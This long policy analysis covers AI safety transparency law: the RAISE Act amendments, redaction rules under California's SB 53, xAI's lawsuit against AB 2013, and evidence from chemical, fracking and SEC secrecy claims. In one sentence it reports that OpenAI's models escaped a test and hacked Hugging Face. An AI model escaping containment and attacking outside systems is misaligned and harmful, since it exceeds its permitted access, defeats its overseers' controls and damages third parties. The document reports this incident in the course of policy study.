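New York nearly had a right of access like the EU's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Its section *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to ask to see a developer's safety protocol. The developer could redact the copy it gave them only where federal law required it. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and could not knowingly mislead by omission.

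Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature when she signed the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law and removed all three of those provisions.

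A better explanation for the loss of access than her complaint is that the two states wanted matching laws, which let companies prepare one set of documents for both. Her complaint is a weaker explanation because the access clause was quite specific about who could see the protocol and what the developer could hide from them.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The act does not specify whether those copies would be unredacted.

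### Enforcement by December 2026

California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission has been able to issue fines for the past four months. No case over an improper redaction has become widely known in either jurisdiction. New York's attorney general cannot bring such a case until January.

Outsiders would probably learn of a challenge to a redaction in California only if it reached court, since a letter asking a company to restore a passage would not be public. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish annual reports under the law with totals for safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, but the law does not require a count of redactions.

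Developers publish documents with marked redactions. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used footnotes to give the reason for each redaction, either intellectual property or public safety. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI stated that publishing its biological attack scenarios could be dangerous. SB 53 lets a developer put its required summaries in a system card, so this statement might serve as the explanation that the law requires.

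Anthropic's policy allows more redaction than California's SB 53. The policy counts "other confidential business information" as intellectual property, while SB 53 protects only trade secrets. If SB 53 had required the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic would have had to argue that even the passage in which METR found no intellectual property was a trade secret. It might have succeeded, because the legal definition is broad. But SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic's risk reports go well beyond the summaries the law requires, so the clause may not apply to the additional material.

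A developer that has to publish only a summary can omit a sensitive fact instead of redacting it. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which rules out the worst omissions, but it does not require a developer to list what it left out of a summary.

Some important models may fall outside the California law. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If so, the law did not require reports on them at release, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model is above the threshold, because developers keep the amount of computing power secret. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk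 is ten times lower.

SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap because it mostly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

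### Hattingh's criticism of the bills

In September 2025, when the American laws were still bills, Hattingh objected mainly that they would let a developer lawfully hide a fact people needed to judge how dangerous a model was, provided the fact was a genuine trade secret. The bills favoured commercial secrecy whenever it conflicted with public knowledge, even if the redactions made a document incomprehensible. He also objected that the bills set up no process for testing trade secret claims, so a developer could hide something that was not really a trade secret.

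The enacted laws do not address his main objection. Neither California nor New York requires developers to publish trade secrets, even when the public needs the information. The EU code likewise lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from the public version, with no exception for public need.

The EU has gone furthest in letting regulators check whether redactions are justified, since its AI Office can compare the public summary with the full report. Hattingh noted that California's bill, unlike those in New York, Illinois and Michigan, did not let the attorney general request the unredacted original, and the final law doesn't either. New York's final law provides a weaker check than its bill did. The laws require developers to justify redactions but, as Hattingh pointed out about the bills, set no standard for a sufficient justification.

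California's attorney general has some ways to challenge a redaction. The law allows only "necessary" redactions, so the attorney general could argue that a document with needless ones does not comply. A false reason for a redaction might also count as a misleading statement about how the company manages risk. The company must keep the unredacted original for five years, which would help because a court could probably order the company to produce it. But the ban on misleading statements excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and the broad definition of a trade secret makes that defense easier to argue. The fine is also small, since one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

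*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose their practices and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. For redactions, verification may depend mostly on employees, because someone would have to give the attorney general a reason to look. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and companies can't use contracts to stop them. An older California statute protects other employees who report violations. Employee reporting could be a real check at Anthropic, where at least 200 people are supposed to see each unredacted risk report. It would be a weaker check at a company that showed the unredacted report to only five people. New York's act has no matching section on whistleblowers.

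### A public-interest exception

One of two changes Hattingh proposed is an exception that would stop a developer from redacting a trade secret if its disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Model weights could remain exempt, and developers could still redact the information on other grounds, such as public safety.

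This is close to the balancing test from Seoul, but with the force of law. Hattingh thinks the burden on developers would be light. Unless someone contested a redaction, the exception would apply only if the developer itself concluded that the public needed to know the secret, could find no other way to inform people, and had no other ground for withholding it.

Anthropic's first sabotage report shows how hard it would be to decide what developers may redact. The report withheld an estimate of the increase in effective compute, and METR agreed with that redaction even though it considered the estimate material. Under Hattingh's exception, Anthropic would have to publish the estimate only if readers could not be reasonably well informed without it, and a rough upper limit might be enough to inform them. Hattingh also cites a stricter rule in a proposed federal law on AI liability. Developers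 who wanted that law's protection could redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product, so Anthropic would probably have had to publish the estimate.

The exception limits only claims of trade secrecy, which leaves a loophole. A developer that wanted to hide a bad result could instead say that publishing it would endanger the public, which is harder for outsiders to test. Legislators could extend the exception to the other grounds for redaction, but they would then risk forcing developers to disclose dangerous information.

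Hattingh wanted the exception in place early because courts treat trade secrets as property and may protect a company's expectation of keeping them. xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law raises the same issue.

### A procedure for contesting redactions

The other change would let the state check whether redactions are justified. A developer would send its redactions to the attorney general with a justification for each, and the attorney general would review them against the legal standard. Before rejecting a redaction, the attorney general would hear from the company and let it suggest another way to disclose the information. The company would then publish the corrected document. Hattingh leaves open whether the review should be compulsory, how much the company must prove, and whether an independent agency should do the work. Rules on hazardous chemicals and fracking already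 have similar procedures.

The work of checking redactions looks manageable for the attorney general. Anthropic made five redactions in a report in March 2026. If each of the twelve companies on METR's list of published safety frameworks made as many in one report, the attorney general would have 60 passages to check. Expertise would be a bigger problem, because judging whether a training detail is valuable to rivals takes someone who understands how companies train models.

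The procedure as Hattingh outlines it does not include a fine for a rejected claim, and the earlier model of pretext shows why that matters. Suppose again that a quarter of developers have real secrets and the rest do not. Reviewers catch a share d of the false claims, and the only consequence is that the developer has to publish. Someone with poor evidence then loses nothing by trying, since the worst outcome is what it would have got by disclosing in the first place. If q is the share with real secrets and r = (1 − q)(1 − d), developers without secrets make a false claim whenever their evidence is below

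t = (√(q² + rq) − q) / r

With q = 0.25, this gives the following results.

| False claims that reviewers catch (d) | Share of all developers that make a false claim | Pretextual share of the secrecy that survives review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 29% | 37% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |

Reviewing redactions makes the ones that remain more believable, so companies are more tempted to justify redactions with false claims. The public still gains, because reviewers force companies to disclose many of the bad results. To deter false claims as well, the state would have to fine companies for them, or at least name the companies whose claims it rejected.

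### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to be wary of giving officials unredacted reports. A developer's secrets can be worth far more than any fine in these laws, and a training method can't be made secret again once it leaks. An official who loses a report suffers almost none of the harm. A government office that held every leading developer's unredacted reports would also be an attractive target for spies.

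Sharing a report with the state adds less risk when many people can already read it. At least 200 employees are supposed to see Anthropic's reports, so giving a few officials access adds little risk unless the government's computers are easier to break into. The state could reduce the risk by reading the report on the company's own systems, as outside reviewers could do with reasoning traces. California already restricts the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

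Developers might also write less down. If officials can demand the unredacted report, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to keep embarrassing or valuable details out of the draft. This is a stronger objection than the risk of leaks, because it could leave the company's own safety staff with worse records. Hattingh accepts that developers would still have considerable freedom to decide what to include and how to phrase it.

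A right of access works better when developers also have a duty to keep records. The first version of the RAISE Act had both, and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The EU code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. A company could still describe a test badly or not run it, but it could not answer a request by saying it had kept no records.

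## xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law

California's safety law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets, but the state's training-data law has no such exception. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

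The case concerns training data, but it is relevant to safety disclosure because a court had to assess an AI developer's claim that disclosure would help its competitors. The same constitutional rules would also apply to a law requiring developers to publish their safety tests.

### What AB 2013 requires

The law covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, including free systems and those released as early as January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics that a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, how the data serves the system's purpose, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected it. The law exempts systems used only for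 security, flying aircraft or national defence.

The law requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't say how detailed it must be, and most of the dispute is about that. A developer could name "public websites" as a source or list the individual websites. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor taken action against anyone.

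### The secrets xAI did not identify

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended enforcement against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. The company set out its argument in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and the methods for cleaning them. According to xAI, competitors that learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. It also described how it keeps this information secret, with confidentiality agreements and access limited by role and by time.

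Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own specifically enough. The company had conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences were valuable. But it had not alleged that any of its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors' datasets, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

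The motion has the same weakness. Its main example of a valuable source is Justia, a website whose legal texts an unnamed developer trains on while others use the courts' own sites. Another passage begins "So long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not", which leaves open whether xAI uses any such datasets.

A developer could have written these passages whether or not it had valuable secrets, so the judge's demand for specifics is a basic test for pretext. xAI had some reason to be vague, since naming a secret source in a public filing would reveal it. However, courts can receive such details under seal, and xAI cited court orders that had protected AI training data in other lawsuits. The ruling leaves xAI free to present better evidence later, so it doesn't settle whether the company has valuable secrets or whether AB 2013 would expose them.

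### Trade secrets as constitutional property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Since 1984, American courts have accepted that a trade secret can be property protected by the amendment. A company that uses it to challenge a disclosure law must show that the law would require it to disclose a real trade secret and that the disclosure amounts to a taking.

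xAI argued for two kinds of taking. One is a per se taking, in which the government simply appropriates property, as when it builds a road across someone's land. xAI reasoned that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so forced publication takes all of it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won with this argument. He adds that traditional takings law fits trade secrets awkwardly, because publication destroys a secret without giving anyone else possession of it.

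The other kind is a regulatory taking, in which a rule damages property so badly and unfairly that the state has to pay. Courts weigh three factors: the economic damage, the character of the government's action (including its public purpose), and whether the owner, when investing, could reasonably have expected to keep the property. Judge Bernal rejected xAI's takings claim because xAI gave too little detail about the secrets, so its arguments on these factors remain largely untested.

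### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* was about safety test data on health and environmental effects, which Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to sell a pesticide in the United States. Monsanto objected to a federal law that let the agency publish some of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

The court first held that the data was property, because state law recognised it as a trade secret. It then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which depended on the date of submission because the law had changed twice.

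| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would publication be a taking? | Closest equivalent for AI safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | It did not promise secrecy | No | Results that a developer gave a state before any law covered them |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would keep data secret if the company marked it as a trade secret and it qualified | Yes | The summaries of internal-use risks that developers send California, which public records laws don't cover |
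| After September 1978 | The agency could publish health and safety data | No | Tests run after a law has announced that developers must publish them |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products. Even for the middle period, the court did not block the law but told Monsanto to seek compensation from the federal government. xAI says it wants an injunction because California offers no way to get compensation.

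By this reasoning, a state could require developers to publish the results of future safety tests with little risk of a taking, if it announced the rule first. Its legal case would be weaker if it ordered them to publish passages they had already redacted under SB 53, because they could argue that they had relied on the right to redact. New models come out every few months, so a rule for future tests would soon cover most of the information that matters.

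According to xAI, it began developing models in March and April 2023, and California's legislature first considered AB 2013 in January 2024. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, before the bill, but released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed it. The takings claim is therefore strongest for Grok-1. That model's data is probably worth the least to rivals because it is the oldest, though a company may reuse good sources for years.

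xAI says that state and federal trade secret law led it to expect protection from the start. But Monsanto could not rely on a general expectation of secrecy for its pre-1972 data. Hattingh also points out that California has long required companies to disclose such things as the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that in 2023 there was no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data.

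### Philip Morris v. Reilly

xAI's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which a federal appeals court in Boston decided in 2002. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking this could reduce health risks.

The court struck the requirement down as a taking. Its lead opinion weighed the same three factors that apply to xAI:

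- The companies had spent heavily on their recipes and kept them secret, and federal law let them report ingredients in a combined list that did not identify brands. They could reasonably expect secrecy.
- The economic damage was potentially "tremendous", because the lists would make it much easier for competitors to work out the recipes.
- The state had shown only that publication might help. To destroy a valuable secret, the opinion said, it needed "more than a possible beneficial effect".

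The lead opinion also rejected the idea that the companies had accepted disclosure in return for being allowed to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts, because it did not regard selling a lawful product as a special favour from the state. If courts took the same view of AI, announcing a disclosure rule in advance would protect the rule from legal challenge less than *Monsanto* suggests.

Whether a law on safety tests would survive a challenge under *Reilly* would depend on what developers had to publish. Anyone with access to a model can measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, and that rate is nothing like a recipe. An unreleased model's score on a virology test reveals more, but a rival can't build a model from a score. The closest equivalent to an ingredient list is a full account of how the developer trained the model to refuse, particularly if the same method improves commercial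 skills. To require that account, the state would need evidence that publishing it would make people safer and that a summary, or a report to officials, would not work as well.

The state would also have a stronger purpose than California has in the xAI case. Hattingh expects courts to look more favourably on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act than on AB 2013 because those laws aim to prevent catastrophes and exempt trade secrets. A law with the public-interest exception he proposed would lose the advantage of exempting trade secrets.

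California is in the Ninth Circuit, where *Reilly* is not binding but the more recent *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) is. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a takings challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices. The law lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it, although the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation notes that the state had never done so. One judge who dissented on another issue agreed that the takings challenge failed, because Oregon's trade secret law had long included a public-interest exception and companies could not reasonably have expected absolute secrecy.

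xAI distinguishes its own case by pointing out that Oregon decides case by case whether the public needs a secret, while AB 2013 requires publication in every case. That is a fair point if the summaries contain secrets at all. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to hear *Stolfi*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one question in the petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever have reasonable expectations of secrecy. AI was hardly a highly regulated industry when xAI started, so a ruling limited to such industries might not help California much.

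### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI came closest to winning with its argument that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The result depends largely on how strictly a court reviews the law:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this test, and xAI wants the courts to apply it.
- Intermediate scrutiny, which Judge Bernal applied, requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary.
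- A more lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies to factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce. California's supporters on appeal want this one.

Judge Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which helps customers compare products. PPC Land reports that he thought it strained credulity to claim that no consumer could use the information. He also rejected xAI's theory that the state was trying to influence the output of xAI's models. xAI relied on a passage about biased data, but it came from a labour federation that supported the bill. However, he had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which is less than the likelihood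 that an injunction requires.

The speech claim threatens safety laws more than the takings claim does. A law that lets developers redact trade secrets is easier to defend against a takings claim, but developers can still object that it compels them to speak.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

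Even Judge Bernal's reasoning applies only partly to safety tests. Test results can help customers choose between products on sale, but results for a model used only inside the company can't, and the victims of a catastrophe may not be customers. The kind of statement may also matter. In a recent case, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If courts treat AI the same way, a state could more easily require developers to publish test scores than their judgements about how dangerous a model is.

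xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and a summary might have to be "100 words or 100 pages". The judge was not persuaded at this stage. He observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He left open whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, since xAI had not said that it had any.

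The vagueness claim is also in tension with the takings claim, because it is hard to show that the law forces xAI to disclose trade secrets if nobody can tell how much detail the law requires. xAI concedes that on some topics, such as whether its data includes copyrighted material, a yes or no answer would not reveal its trade secrets.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused proceedings in his own court until it rules, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal is only about whether xAI should get temporary relief, although the judges' reasoning could largely decide the rest of the case.

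According to Popular AI, xAI now argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

The less detail California says it needs, the easier the law is to defend in court, but the less the public learns from the summaries. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) supports the state with a similar argument, comparing the summary to an ingredient label and stressing that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison is slightly awkward because the court in *Reilly* struck down a law about ingredient lists, although that law required much more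 detail than most labels do.

### What xAI and its rivals published

xAI published a summary the day after it sued. It called this a limited disclosure that did not reveal its trade secrets, and said it feared that the state would demand more. The summary names broad groups of sources, including public internet data and material from third parties.

OpenAI's summary is much the same. Popular AI reports that it covers the company's systems together and lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives around 2018 as the start of collection. Anthropic has also complied, and neither company sued. Sokhansanj describes both rivals' summaries as general, especially OpenAI's.

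These summaries are good evidence that a vague disclosure does little competitive harm. A competitor could have guessed that OpenAI trains on public websites and licensed data. Sokhansanj thinks that if California accepts summaries like these, xAI would probably have to show why the same level of detail would hurt it more than its rivals. That would be difficult, because xAI says its summary gave away nothing valuable.

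We can learn almost nothing from the rivals' compliance about how much a developer would lose by publishing a detailed summary, which might name each source, give its share of the data and explain how the developer filtered it. If publishing one would mean a loss of 0.3, on the scale used earlier for the disclosure models, and there is a 10 percent chance that the state will demand it, the expected loss is 0.03. A developer that would lose 0.05 by suing will therefore publish a vague summary and not sue, even though it has a secret worth protecting. It may also hope that xAI wins, since a ruling against the law would help every developer. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero for training-data properties in the Transparency Index, which suggests that they want to keep the details private too.

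xAI's decision to sue is not strong evidence of valuable secrets either. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes that the company also sued Colorado in April 2026 over that state's AI law, which suggests a broader objection to regulation. The company may also fear copyright claims, since even a general summary could give an illustrator a source and a range of dates to check for her own drawings.

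A court could tell these motives apart if the attorney general rejected one of the summaries and said what was missing. xAI would then have to explain, under seal if necessary, what a rival could do with that item.

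## Older industries where secrecy claims were checked

METR has compared only a handful of AI developers' secrecy claims with the text they cover, and xAI never gave the court specific secrets to assess. Chemical makers, fracking companies and listed companies have made similar claims for decades, and officials have reviewed thousands of them. Economists have also looked for patterns that should appear only if companies are hiding bad news.

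### Chemical companies and the EPA

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, chemical companies have to tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about new chemicals and about evidence that a chemical is dangerous. They can mark what they submit as confidential business information, which the EPA must then protect. The law doesn't allow this for health and safety studies.

Hampshire Research Associates, a consultancy, examined companies' confidentiality claims from 1979 to 1990 for the EPA and published its report in 1992. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarises the report. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that wanted fewer such claims, but the figures come from the EPA's own records. Companies claimed confidentiality in more than a quarter of the notices that warned the EPA of a substantial risk, and in four fifths of those cases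 they kept the chemical's name secret.

Companies claimed secrecy more often once they no longer had to justify it. Until 1982, the EPA made companies justify a secrecy claim about a new chemical when they submitted the notice, and about 70 percent of notices kept the chemical's identity secret. The EPA then dropped the requirement, and the share reached 92 percent by 1990. In substantial-risk notices, the share with claims rose from between 15 and 18 percent in 1983–85 to 48 percent in 1990. Real trade secrets probably did not become about three times as common in that time. Companies had probably learned that they risked nothing by making a claim. A false claim carried no penalty, while an EPA employee who wrongly released confidential information could face criminal charges.

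In 1990 the EPA challenged every secrecy claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and in each case the company withdrew or narrowed the claim. One company had concealed both its own name and the chemical's. It explained that the health effect in its study was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" until it had done more research, a reason unrelated to competition. Hampshire concluded that companies appeared to be using such claims to avoid embarrassment.

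Later challenges had the same result. In 2005 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that the EPA challenged about 14 secrecy claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of them.

These failure rates of close to 100 percent make the problem look worse than it was. The 1990 test covered studies that could not legally be kept secret, and by 2005 officials were choosing to check claims they already suspected. A company may also give up a valid claim because defending it would cost more than the secret is worth.

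Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to review all claims about the identity of chemicals on the market and at least a quarter of most other claims. The results are therefore much more informative about ordinary claims. The table shows the final decisions listed in the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* for cases received between June 2016 and April 2025.

| Decision | Cases | Share |
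|---|---|---|
| EPA approved all the claims it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| EPA denied all of them | 3,042 | 28% |
| EPA approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |

At least one claim failed in 39 percent of these cases. Companies withdrew their claims in another 573 cases, and counting those as failures raises the share to 42 percent. An EPA count from before the agency changed its method in 2021 gives 44 percent without withdrawals and 56 percent with them.

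A claim can be denied because the company filled in the form badly or misunderstood the law, so a denial doesn't prove that the claim was a pretext. The EPA publishes a short rationale for each decision, so a researcher could sort the denials by cause. Even if every denied claim was a pretext, officials still accepted most of the claims they checked, whereas the 1990 test alone would have suggested that almost none would survive.

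Companies make far fewer secrecy claims when claiming is harder. Another US law requires factories to file forms reporting the toxic chemicals they release. In 1988, according to Denison, companies made 23 trade secret claims on more than 70,000 forms, or about one per 3,000. The law required companies to justify each claim immediately and have a senior official certify it. It also punished false claims, allowed secrecy for only a few kinds of information, and required the public version of each form to show what had been withheld. Some of the difference must come from the kind of information involved, because a newly invented chemical is more likely to be a real secret than a solvent released from a factory's chimney. Because these rules all applied at once, nobody can say which mattered most.

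### Fracking and the separate lists

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. Since 2011 they have listed the ingredients in an online registry, FracFocus, which many states require them to use. According to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*, the companies decide for themselves which ingredients are trade secrets, with no uniform criteria or outside check.

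Companies usually justify withholding an ingredient by saying that competitors could otherwise reconstruct a product's recipe. FracFocus developed a format to prevent this. In the older format, a company that used Halliburton's corrosion inhibitor HAI-404M would list the inhibitor's ingredients under its name. The newer format lists all the products in one place and all the chemicals in another, so a reader learns that methanol went down the well but not which product contained it. If companies were withholding ingredients to protect recipes, they should withhold far fewer in the newer format.

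Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports that researchers found early on that withholding rates were more than 75 percent lower when companies didn't tie chemicals to products. But very few companies had chosen this new format then. In 2016 the registry made it the default, which allowed a better test. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, analysed 108,137 forms and counted how many withheld at least one ingredient.

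| Period | Ingredients listed by product | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 change | 91% | 56% |
| July to September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October to December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

The advantage of separate lists disappeared within about two years. The early volunteers were probably companies that were already more willing to disclose. But the format did seem to help some other companies. Those that switched to it completely went from withholding information on 92 percent of forms to 78 percent, while those that never used it went only from 98 to 95 percent.

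The recipe argument may have been sincere even though companies kept withholding ingredients. A new and unusual ingredient can be valuable even if nobody knows which product contains it, and a well operator can't disclose what its supplier won't tell it. Trickey and colleagues also counted a form with one missing ingredient the same as a form with dozens, so they could have missed partial improvements. But if companies can withhold whatever they like without consequence, making disclosure safer may not lead to much more of it. That is discouraging for proposals that AI developers publish summaries without the sensitive details.

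California went further in 2016 and required companies to report every ingredient to the state, even trade secrets, in separate lists. Companies withheld nothing on the 370 forms from California. Virginia's forms all used separate lists too, but the state had no such rule, and companies withheld information on 49 percent of them. The requirement seems to have mattered more than the format. What companies lost by complying is unknown, and some may have avoided using their most valuable products in California.

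In hydraulic fracturing, the share of disclosure forms with a secrecy claim rose from 79.3 percent in 2014 to 87.5 percent in 2022, according to Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024) in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*. They describe state oversight of these claims as limited or absent and find no federal oversight. The weight of the secret ingredients quadrupled to 2.96 billion pounds a year, partly because companies were using much more fluid per well and had begun to claim secrecy for more of the sand and similar grains that hold the cracks open.

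### Redacted contracts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires listed companies to publish their important contracts. Companies may redact a passage if it is not material (important to investors) and publishing it would harm them competitively. Economists can't read the redacted passages, so they have to infer why companies redact by looking at which ones do it, when they do it and what happens to them afterwards.

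*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found more redaction in competitive industries, as the theory of proprietary costs predicts, but also among companies that were losing money. A company with losses has more bad news to hide, but it may also be less able to survive if a rival copies it. Knowing which companies redact is therefore not enough to tell why they do it.

The losses companies accept to keep information secret are more informative. Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016), in *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering*, found that nearly 40 percent of companies going public redacted some information. These companies had the characteristics expected of companies protecting information from rivals, and they sold their shares further below the price at which the shares soon traded than other companies did. A company that redacted only to impress investors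 would have little reason to accept a lower price.

To detect hidden bad news, researchers need some sign of it that the company hasn't published. The accounting professors Bao, Kim and Su used short selling, as they explain in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they work hard to find out about a company's problems. Bao, Kim and Su removed the part of short selling that had other explanations. The rest predicted falling share prices, less buying by the company's own managers and later downward corrections to the company's accounts, which made it a reasonable measure of bad news that managers already knew.

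Companies requested more redactions in the quarter after this measure rose, even after accounting for the competition they faced. The effect was stronger where managers had less to fear from lawsuits and large investors. Companies that redact to protect something valuable should tend to do well later, while those that redact to hide trouble should do badly. Requests made when the measure was low did precede good results, and those made when it was high preceded poor ones. Companies were therefore using the same legal justification both to protect valuable information and to hide trouble.

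The paper also mentions Tesla, which lost $955 million over two quarters of 2017 while requesting almost 3,000 redactions. That fits the paper's theory, but one company's losses can't show what it redacted or why.

Companies may also redact contracts for reasons unrelated to rivals or investors. In *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, Yoo (2019) found that companies redacted more when wage negotiations were near, as measured by the dates on which union contracts expire. Those dates don't affect how useful a supply contract is to a competitor. The effect was stronger when the union had trouble predicting the company's prospects. In *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs*, Su similarly found that companies under closer scrutiny from the tax authorities redacted more.

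In April 2019, the SEC stopped requiring companies to ask permission before redacting a contract. SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023) describes a study by Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, who found that redactions then became 23 percent more frequent. The extra redactions aren't necessarily dishonest. Profitable companies and those with large research budgets were more likely to start redacting, and they may have had real secrets that had not previously been worth applying to protect.

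Trades by insiders are better evidence of a problem. Managers and other insiders bought and sold more of their company's shares immediately after it filed a redacted contract, which would be odd if the missing text were unimportant. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, report that this trading became more pronounced after the SEC stopped checking redactions in advance. The share prices of redacting companies also took longer to reflect new information. So some redactions broke the rule against withholding material information, although the claim of competitive harm may have been true. Yoon doubts that information is often both competitively harmful and immaterial, because information that would help a rival is likely to interest an investor too. METR found the same overlap in Anthropic's first sabotage report, where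 two redactions were commercially justified but removed information that mattered to the risk assessment.

### Korean manufacturers' costs

*Breaking it Down* (Berger, Choi and Tomar, 2019) found that Korean manufacturers withheld cost information mainly because of competition. Listed companies in Korea had to publish a breakdown of their manufacturing costs into raw materials, labour and overheads until 2004, when the regulator made it voluntary. The study compared the companies that stopped publishing with those that continued.

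They first measured how unusual each company's costs were. If m, l and o are the shares of its costs that go on materials, labour and overheads, and a bar marks the industry average, the measure is

D = (m − m̄)² + (l − l̄)² + (o − ō)²

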